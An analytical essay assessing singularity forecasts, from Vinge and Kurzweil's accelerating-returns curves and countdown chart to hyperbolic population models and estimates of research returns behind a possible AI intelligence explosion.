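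Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Fortnow, published a draft from about two years earlier in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Gasarch, 2026). The draft explained why he accepted three assumed limits. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the others concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. By November all three had turned out to be false. A fourth assumption he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so he scored himself one out of four.

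His reasons in the draft had been that many people had tried and failed to beat these limits, and that he personally thought they were real. He wished he had a theorem to back this up. The record of failure was weaker evidence than it looked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which partly explains why the reputation lasts.

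Most of Gasarch's failed limits were only slightly wrong, though. The old method for the three-numbers problem takes about n² steps, and Anthropic's takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about one per cent, ignoring constant factors. A prediction that even a superintelligence would need roughly n² steps would still hold. Gasarch suggested retreating to a looser conjecture, that no method beats n^1.5, while allowing that AI might narrowly beat that limit too. A forecast with a margin like this is safer than one based on the exact conjecture, but how wide the margin should be is again a matter of opinion.

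A proved limit allows a definite prediction about any superintelligence, whatever it wants. One example concerns the multiplication of square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows. In August 2026 Google DeepMind got the exponent below 2.37117, and in October OpenAI got it down to 2.25. Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, recalls that he expected either a further improvement or a long silence, which would have made him suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. In November OpenAI proved that it was, by showing that any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Even a superintelligence using such a circuit would therefore need at least about 2.8 million of these operations to multiply two tables with a thousand rows.

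This limit holds only for arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or fractions as single operations. Nobody has proved it for circuits that work on individual bits, so a superintelligence might be able to avoid the limit by using those.

Gasarch was surprised because a proof of optimality had never occurred to him as a possibility, rather than because he had judged it unlikely. He works in the field and had written about that very number five weeks earlier. A list of probabilities can cover an outcome nobody has considered only by including a category such as "something else", and the events of autumn 2026 suggest that experts give that category too little probability.

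Their forecasts of timing were no better. In *AI, Math, the document-drop*, Gasarch (2026) recalls predicting in 2006 that the Unique Games Conjecture would be resolved in five years, which was wrong, and in 2016 that it would be resolved in ten, which was right. By January 2026 he was thinking of another ten to twenty years, but the proof came within the year. His 2016 forecast shows that people can predict that a problem will be resolved without knowing the answer. His 2026 forecast shows that knowing more about a field doesn't always make predictions more accurate.

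Broad forecasts did better. At a mathematics meeting in January 2025, the mathematician Lev Reyzin showed a slide stating that proofs were "amenable to chess techniques" and that mathematicians' days were numbered. The blog post *Our Days Are Numbered* (Fortnow, 2025) includes a photograph of the slide. Reyzin didn't name a theorem or give a date, but he was right about the direction. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that we were a long way from an AI that could fill in the details of one of his proofs and check it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still predicts that it won't settle P versus NP without new techniques from people.

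### Understanding the answer afterwards

In 1985, as a new graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours working through a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing," he writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow, 2026). He came to understand the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

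Lean can do what Fortnow did that year without getting tired. A machine-checked proof shows that a result is true, but people may still not understand why. According to the Chinese science reporter Xu Yue (许悦, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*), Impagliazzo found the first version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis disproof that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and his group prepared a clearer one before the release. Understanding then came quickly. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm. Less than four weeks after the release, a blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined the argument for general readers (Siggy, 2026, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*).

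The result surprised experts, but they could follow it once they had it. This is roughly what Hanson would have expected, and it counts against the idea that we can't understand a result we couldn't have found ourselves.

One reason people could follow such proofs is that AI built many of them from ideas people already had. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an AI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. The proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets past the point where his strategy failed. Another AI proof showed that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must always differ in colour. The AI found a new use for an old notion, colourings whose regions have a well-defined area, whereas Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that it searched cleverly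 for a bigger counterexample of the usual kind. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes an earlier result on distances between points that also applied familiar tools in a new way.

Vinge's strongly superhuman minds might not work with anything we would recognise, so these cases can't rule out such minds. Mathematics is also an unusually easy test, because people can read a theorem's statement and check its proof, however they came by it. If a superintelligence recommended an economic policy or a drug, there might be no proof to simplify, and people would have to decide whether to trust the recommendation long before they understood it.

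Vinge attributed the unpredictability to humans' limited intelligence, but a shortage of time may also explain some of it. In September, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that no mathematician could say where the subject would be in three months. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, thought that if they held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous thirty years. Three weeks later, Aaronson (2026) learned from his students that the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been disproved, while he and his colleagues were still struggling to understand the earlier results. The mathematics site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels papers by how much of them people understand, and the label on this one is "some parts".

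People can fall behind even if they are able to understand every result in that backlog, because results may arrive faster than anyone can read them. For a single theorem, the group working on the 3-SAT proof plans to write a version that people can read in full, hold an online review before the end of 2026 and meet in person in 2027.

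## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his milestone chart

Kurzweil also expects people to fall behind, but only those who refuse to merge with their machines. Vinge argued from what superhuman minds would be like, whereas Kurzweil extrapolates from past trends. His 2005 book has more than forty graphs, mostly of information technologies that have improved at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades, and he thinks these trends will lead to the Singularity by 2045.

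Kurzweil accepts that nobody can predict which company or design will win. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, while only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Physicists can also derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived the chipmakers' rate of progress from anything more basic. Trust in the curves therefore depends heavily on Kurzweil's explanation of why they keep rising.

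### Why progress should speed up

Kurzweil gave that explanation in an essay, *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It goes roughly like this:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces tools for making the next. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on the old ones.
2. The process therefore speeds up, and its results improve exponentially.
3. Success attracts money, so the percentage rate of improvement rises as well.
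4. Any single method runs out in the end, and its progress follows an S-curve. When the curve flattens, people switch to a new method and growth continues. Kurzweil calls the switch a paradigm shift.
5. Biological evolution worked in the same way, and technology continues it.

Computing is his main evidence. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The computing speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

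The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. Suppose also that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, and W grows exponentially. If spending on computers grows exponentially too, at a rate r, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(rt)·W. Its solution is a double exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil slips in the algebra and gets a formula with t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

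The argument depends mostly on the assumption that new knowledge never gets harder to find. If doubling W instead raised its rate of growth by only 41 per cent, so that dW/dt was proportional to the square root of W, then W would grow only as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Tools would still help to make better tools, so step 1 can be true even if step 2 is false.

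Kurzweil's later figures can be used to test step 3. His fitted formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), which implies a 220,000-fold improvement from 2005 to 2023. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the improvement since the 2005 book at about 11,200-fold. That is a doubling every sixteen months, whereas the formula predicts one every eleven months by 2023. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, but the growth rate did not keep rising. The 2024 book also limits the law to information technologies.

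Only the past record supports step 4. By 2001, four changes of method had kept computing on its curve, which makes a fifth plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole chain must flatten too, because a series of small S-curves usually forms part of a larger one (*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, 2012). Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a limit, but he puts it far beyond 2045.

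Modis is probably right that there is a ceiling, but his method is poor at locating it. An S-curve fitted to the world's population since 1900 levels off at around nine or ten billion, while the one he fits to the past two thousand years levels off at 1,750 billion, in about the year 2700. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for a while at about a third of the population, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the world was online.

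### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil applies the law to progress as a whole. He says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This is his most quoted number. On the same scale, the twentieth century brought roughly 20 years of progress.

If the rate of progress in 2000 is one year of progress per year and it doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. If every year in a decade counts at the rate reached at the end of that decade, the first decade gives 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the last 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Kurzweil must have used roughly this method. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of progress for the next 90 years and 20,000 for the next 100, and the method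 produces 10,220 and 20,460.

But the rate reaches its decade-end value only at the end of each decade. If it rises continuously, the total is (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

| Rate applied to each decade | 20th century | 21st century |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the decade's end | 20 years | 20,460 years |
| Continuously rising rate | 14.4 years | 14,760 years |
| Rate at the decade's start | 10 years | 10,230 years |

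The shortcut inflates progress in both centuries by the same factor, so it doesn't affect his other claim, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. It does change estimates for nearer dates. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a century of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years. Assuming continuous growth, it would take 30 years.

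The total depends far more on the assumed ten-year doubling time than on the method of adding up. If the rate of progress doubles every twelve years, the century brings about 5,600 years of progress, and if it doubles every eight, about 67,000. Kurzweil can measure how fast computing gets cheaper, but "progress" in general has no agreed unit, and nobody can measure its doubling time to within two years. In 2001 he estimated that the twentieth century amounted to 25 years of progress, and in 2005 he put it at 20.

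### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil is famous for two predictions, and he kept the dates of both in 2024. He expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, which means that judges conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. He expects the Singularity to follow in about 2045.

He based the earlier date on a comparison with the brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he had lowered the estimate to 10^16, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected the software to come from increasingly detailed brain scans, which would give researchers working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s.

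Kurzweil's date has held up well. AI experts surveyed in 2018 predicted human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate to 2029, and they later moved it to as early as 2026. Kurzweil remarked that this technically made him one of the slower forecasters. In late 2026, AI systems are refuting conjectures that leading computer scientists believed, though the systems still make some mistakes that a competent person would not.

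However, developers got there by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data rather than by the route he described, and nobody has a working model of the whole brain. Kurzweil was arguably right about hardware. He recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, told him in 1964 that stacking many layers might overcome its limits. The idea needed far more computing power than anyone had then, and it became practical at scale only in the 2010s.

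AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the later date as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much computation would transform society. Ten billion human brains, at 10^16 calculations per second each, total 10^26. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines it buys in one year would have a billion times the power of all human brains today.

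To get from 10^16 in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045, price-performance must double 33 times in 25 years, or once every nine months. At the sixteen months Kurzweil now reports, it would take 44 years, until 2064. More spending could shorten this, with a tenfold increase saving about four years. Kurzweil has also reduced his forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his earlier forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold", but his 2024 book puts the figure in the millions. A thousandfold reduction saves ten doublings, or 13 years, which brings the weaker forecast much closer to 2045.

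### Does an exponential have a special date?

Kurzweil places the Singularity at the point where machines reach a billion times human brainpower, but his curve doesn't change there. By his figures, the computers built in a single year would match all human brains in the early 2030s, and he could have called that the Singularity. He chose the later point because he thought the earlier one would not yet transform human intelligence enough, which is a judgement about consequences that the graph doesn't help with.

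An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. If something doubles every decade, a graph of it from 1905 to 2005 looks the same as one from 1925 to 2025, except that the numbers on the vertical axis are four times as large. Both graphs look flat for most of their length and steep near the end. In 2005 *The Singularity Is Near* placed humanity near the "knee of the curve", where the growth becomes noticeable. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

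A date on the curve is special only in comparison with something that stays fixed. The 2029 forecast compares the curve with unaided human ability, which changes very little. Kurzweil's other definition of the Singularity, the time when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, might also provide a fixed comparison. But he gives no measure of how fast people can follow progress, and they will not all lose track in the same year. A mathematician may fall behind in mathematics long before a farmer notices anything unusual in farming.

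### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which begins with the origin of life and ends with the World Wide Web. For each major event, the horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the points fall close to a straight line.

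A straight line at this angle means that the wait between one event and the next is about the same fraction of the earlier event's age. Suppose events happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The waits between them are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years, each half the age of the earlier event, so the points line up perfectly.

The chart's axes make it easy to get a nearly straight line. The wait between one event and the next cannot exceed the time from the first event to the present, because the next event has also already happened, so every point must lie below a diagonal. The log scales then hide most of the variation below that diagonal. Modis gives dates for 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and the wait after each one ranges from 35 to 90 per cent of the time back to the present. This large spread takes up less than half of one power of ten on a chart that covers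 about ten.

If the listed events had come regularly, for example one every hundred million years, the points would be level and would not produce Kurzweil's line. The line therefore shows a real pattern in the lists, whose events thin out in proportion to age. The reason could be that history sped up, or that people remember recent events better. Modis himself raises the second possibility. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone in a thousand years would know what either was.

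In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that by then revolutionary inventions should have been about a week apart.

Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present cannot reach into the future. He is right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only through the recent past, where the axis works. Kurzweil added that the chart was meant only to show that evolution had accelerated, and that a forecast needs a graph with an ordinary time axis, so by his account the countdown chart cannot be used to forecast the singularity.

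The chart also fits badly with the rule that progress doubles every decade. If a paradigm shift took ten years in 2000 and the rate had always doubled every decade, a shift in 1900 would have taken about 10,000 years. Kurzweil says the doubling time has been shrinking, which avoids this absurd result, but his figure of 20 years of progress for the twentieth century assumes a fixed ten-year doubling. A straight line on his axes is closer to hyperbolic than to exponential growth, and Andrey Korotayev has fitted a hyperbolic curve to the milestones.

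### Who chose the events

The biologist PZ Myers objected that a similar countdown could be made for cows. Much of the biological part of Kurzweil's chart consists of the groups to which humans belong: mammals, primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and finally *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group lies within the one before, so it has to be younger. For cattle, the series would be mammals, even-toed ungulates, ruminants, bovids, the genus *Bos* and domestic cattle, which appeared roughly ten thousand years ago. These milestones would approach the present in much the same way, although nobody thinks evolution was accelerating towards cattle.

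Myers's point seriously undermines the first few billion years of the chart. It has less force for the last ten thousand, because only humans invented writing and printing. Kurzweil could give up the biological half and still argue that technology has accelerated, but he would lose his evidence that a single law covers both biology and technology.

The technological half has a different problem: Kurzweil divides recent events more finely than old ones. The computer and the personal computer are separate points, but agriculture is a single point, although it took thousands of years and included the domestication of several animals and dozens of crops. Without the personal computer, the gap between the computer and the Web would be more than forty years, and the steepest part of the recent acceleration would disappear. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) criticizes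 the chart for omitting aircraft, nuclear weapons and spaceflight. Their absence shows how much freedom Kurzweil had in choosing milestones, but hardly that he rigged the chart to exaggerate the acceleration, since adding them would crowd the twentieth century even more.

Kurzweil replies that the trend "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He plotted fifteen lists together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the combined plot showed the same line, but thicker.

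The lists are less independent than that suggests. All of them come from two articles by Modis, who has explained how he assembled them. One list consists of his own guesses. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, and Modis added the dates. Both were heavily influenced by the other twelve he had collected. The fifteenth is the average of thirteen of the others. Of the remaining twelve, one was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. Only Sagan's covers the whole period with its own dates.

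Twelve separate authors can still share a point of view. Several of them were writing about human origins, so they naturally paid more attention to events closer to modern humans. Their agreement on the date of the first mammals reflects fossil evidence, but they may agree that the printing press belongs on a list and the taming of the horse does not only because they read similar history books. A better test would have people choose events by a fixed rule without knowing the list's purpose. It would also check whether the events on lists drawn up in 1900 or 1500 cluster near the date of the list. If they do, the clustering comes at least partly from the people making the lists.

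Modis drew the opposite forecast from the same data. An exponential fitted to his milestones predicted new ones in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, while an S-curve predicted none until about 2033. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the three appeared and counts this in favour of the S-curve. But this test also depends on who decides what counts as a milestone, and an admirer of Kurzweil might nominate the neural networks of the 2010s. Boyer forecast that the next two milestones would be the devastation of other species by human activity and the disappearance of humans.

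### How the forecasts have turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate. Some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a percentage depends on how generously the marker reads vague wording, and safe predictions count as much as bold ones. He had predicted, for instance, that by 2009 computers would disappear and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas. A generous marker might cite smartphones and laboratory prototypes, but most people in 2009 used ordinary screens.

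Forecasts with numbers or definite outcomes are easier to judge. These come from the 2001 essay and the material published with the 2005 book:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10^16 calculations per second around 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys the same power by 2020 | A good graphics card managed about 3 × 10^13 at standard precision, some 300 times less |
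| Computers read and understand documents on their own in the 2010s | Language models could do this well by the early 2020s |
| Medicine can overcome most major diseases in the 2010s | It could not |
| Researchers have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | They do not |

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate about what computers would be able to do and least accurate about living bodies. Even his large miss on price sets the forecast back only about eleven years, at one doubling every sixteen months. He expected biology to become an information technology and then to improve at the same pace, and part of it did. The cost of reading a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent since the 2005 book, but cancer and heart disease persist because knowing a gene's sequence is only a small part of finding a treatment.

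At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought this much too slow. Researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene, and he expected drugs for people in five to ten years. The United States approved semaglutide for obesity in 2021, eighteen years after the conference, but it works mainly by reducing appetite.

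## Whether growth can run to infinity in finite time

Of the curves Kurzweil relies on, only the one in his countdown chart is hyperbolic, the kind that reaches infinity in finite time. Hyperbolic and exponential growth may look alike for a long time, and the difference between them comes from a single exponent.

### The equation

Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows according to

dy/dt = k · y^(1+e)

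The left side is the speed of growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate as a proportion of y, which is k·y^e. If e is zero, the rate is always k and growth is exponential. As y rises, the rate rises if e is positive and falls if e is negative.

If k = 0.02, e = 1 and y starts at 1, growth starts at 2 per cent a year. The equation is easiest to solve by following 1/y. When y rises by a small amount d, 1/y falls by d/(y(y + d)), which is almost exactly d/y². In a short time t, y rises by about 0.02·y²·t, so 1/y falls by about 0.02·t, however large y is. 1/y therefore falls at a constant rate of 0.02 a year and reaches 0 after 50 years. y doubles in the first 25 years, again in the next 12.5 and again in the next 6.25. It has no value at year 50, because 1/y is then zero.

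The same method works for any positive e if you track 1/y^e. This quantity starts at 1 and falls by e·k a year, so it reaches zero at T = 1/(e·k). With e = 0.1, that takes 500 years.

| e | First four doublings, in years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.1 | in year 50 |
| 0.1 | 33.5, 31.2, 29.1, 27.2 | in year 500 |
| 0 | 34.7, 34.7, 34.7, 34.7 | never |
| −0.5 | 41.4, 58.6, 82.8, 117 | never |

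The curve with e = 0.1 is hard to tell from an exponential. After a century it is only about a quarter higher, a difference that would be easy to miss in rough historical data. The sign of e determines whether the formula ever reaches infinity, but if e is tiny, the date may be too distant to matter.

Suppose some shortage keeps y below 1,000. The usual way to add a ceiling is to multiply the right side of the equation by (1 − y/1,000), which is close to 1 while y is small and zero at the ceiling. With e = 1, the ceiling delays y's first doubling by less than two weeks. In year 50, where the formula without a ceiling has no value, y is about 184. It passes 500 three months later and 990 about three months after that, then approaches 1,000 ever more slowly.

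With a ceiling of 1,000, y no longer reaches infinity, but it still goes from taking 25 years to double to growing more than fivefold in about six months. With a ceiling of 4, y takes 39 years to reach 2 and 77 to reach 3.6, and nobody would notice a burst. Hardly anyone disputes that growth has some ceiling, so the important question for the Singularity is how high it is.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

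In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula of this kind in *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation above, e is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. N becomes infinite when t is 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, the date in the paper's title. The exact day was a joke, since the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

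They expected a positive e because people can cooperate, so a larger population may get better at keeping its members alive. Animals that cannot communicate compete for food instead, and crowding slows their population growth. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) describes later models, which add that more people produce more inventions and that inventions allow more people to live.

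The published multiplier in the growth equation, 5.5 × 10^−12, is correct only if the exponent in the formula is exactly 1. With the published exponent of 0.99, it should be about 4.3 × 10^−12. The error doesn't affect the forecast, because the date and the other constants were fitted directly.

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and 26.6 billion for the start of 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. Most of the 2020 gap opened after 1994. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that the population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to doomsday, although current figures put the two about level by then.

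The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula required population growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3 per cent in 1994 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1 per cent by 2020. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, the population rose above the predicted total, and the gap took about twenty years to close. Someone who watched only the total could have believed the formula until the 1990s.

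Population growth slowed because couples chose to have fewer children as countries grew richer, more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception became widely available. Food shortages, which Malthus would have expected to limit growth, were not the cause. Better technology no longer led to faster population growth, so the feedback behind the formula stopped.

The formula would soon have stopped fitting in any case. Even with very high birth rates and few deaths, a population grows by only about 4 per cent a year without immigration, and the formula required more than that from about 2002. Korotayev says the paper was never meant to claim that the population could become infinite. On his reading, it showed that a centuries-old pattern was about to end.

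The predicted date was less certain than the model's good fit suggested. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday in about 2100 also fit the population record reasonably well. On 13 November 2026, the world population was about 8.3 billion, and the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna hosted the *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* on failed prophecies.

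### Milestones on a hyperbola

Korotayev found nearly the same curve in the milestones behind one of Kurzweil's countdown charts. Following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, he divided one by the number of years between each milestone and the next. The resulting rate of milestones per year closely follows 2.054/(2029 − t). This formula gives about one milestone a millennium 2,000 years before 2029, and about one a century 200 years before.

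The fit has an R² of 0.9989, so the formula accounts for 99.89 per cent of the variation in the rates. Panov's list, which shares no sources with the one Kurzweil used, gives a singularity date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev had many complaints about how both men chose and dated their events, and began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how closely the two fits agreed.

The agreement between the lists has some value as evidence, but the R² is less impressive than it looks. The rates span about eight powers of ten, so a formula can miss individual milestones badly and still account for nearly all the variation. For example, the formula predicts a wait of about 1.1 million years after the first stone tools, but the wait on the list is more than 1.6 million.

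The singular date also depends on only a few recent milestones, because moving it by thirty years makes no difference to how well it fits a milestone two million years ago. The interval after the industrial revolution alone would put the date at 2032, the one after modern physics arrived around 1900 at 2003, and the one after the discoveries of about 1950 at 2042.

Writers who accept much the same history have reached very different dates. Panov's method gave 2004. Harper's *Fresh Look at the Global History* (2020) reviews a volume that Korotayev co-edited, in which one contributor calculates a singularity in 3930. Another, Graeme Snooks, finds that the long trend is exponential, in which case there is no singular date.

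Korotayev took the date of around 2029 as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change would slow for a long time, rather than of an enormous acceleration in technology. His main evidence was that population stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before the date when that curve would reach infinity. He thought the wider slowdown had also begun.

Modis, who models growth with S-curves, also expects it to slow. He estimates that once an S-curve visibly departs from the exponential, only about a tenfold increase remains, a point he makes against Kurzweil's "knee". The logistic formula supports this estimate, since a curve at a tenth of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it started on, which is roughly when the gap might become noticeable.

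Modis also treats the missing milestones as evidence against exponential growth. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) puts their number at five by 2021. But the exponential he fitted is a function of the milestone's number, not of time. Each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have to occur before about 2022. The failed forecast therefore came from a hyperbola that reaches infinity at an early date, and it isn't evidence against slower growth that is exponential in time, such as Kurzweil's computing trends.

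A year later, Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. That is ten years before the S-curve's date of 2033 and fourteen years after the other fit's first date of 2009, so it is hard to call either forecast a success. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. One of the four main lists behind this forecast came from ChatGPT, though Modis checked and edited it.

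### Do the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better?

Human population stopped growing hyperbolically because people had fewer children as they became richer. A company with better AI has a strong incentive to run more of it, so AI research could have the feedback that human population growth lost. Good's intelligence explosion amounts to a claim that e is positive for machine intelligence.

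Hanson objected in 1998 that designers tend to make the easiest improvements first. A better machine therefore faces harder problems. Growth accelerates only if the machine's ability rises faster than the difficulty of those problems, and Good's argument considers only the rise in ability.

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress in understanding a natural system slows as scientists go deeper, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. They thought that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the mind, and that faster hardware would not provide one. Kurzweil replied that the genome, which holds the brain's design, can be compressed to about 50 million bytes, so the design cannot be hopelessly complex.

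Allen and Greaves's premise about software has not held up well, since developers trained today's AI systems without first working out how people think. The complexity brake could still apply to a different problem, such as understanding the networks well enough to improve them deliberately, but they did not show that it does.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most thorough case against sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which mainly disputes arguments by David Chalmers and Bostrom. He says that a claim of such growth needs unusually strong evidence. He doubts it because ideas get harder to find, a single step that won't speed up can hold back the rest, and physical resources are limited. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it improves.

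Thorstad supports the first of these reasons with work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, measured as the percentage improvement per researcher, had fallen sharply.

But this does not show that e would be negative if machines did the research, because ideas can get steadily harder to find without getting harder fast enough to stop an explosion. In those forty-odd years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. This didn't happen because the researchers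 were people, and their number grew only as fast as companies could hire them.

A different weakness of Thorstad's comparison of intelligence with hardware is that it depends on how we measure intelligence. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady gains in tasks such as chess. But every 400 points on the Elo scale multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds, and chess gives us no basis for deciding which of the two measures intelligence. The exponent e avoids this problem if we measure only how much improvements in AI speed up further AI research.

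### Estimates for AI research

The exponent depends on what economists call the return to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work, the exponent is e = 1 − 1/r, which is positive if r is more than 1.

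Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r from recent growth rates. Efficiency, measured by the computing needed for a given result, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, which gives an r of 1.07. The paper also lists earlier estimates by researchers at Epoch AI and Forethought.

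| Field, with year of estimate | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI software, mainly running language models (2026) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, Epoch AI (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, Forethought (2025) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

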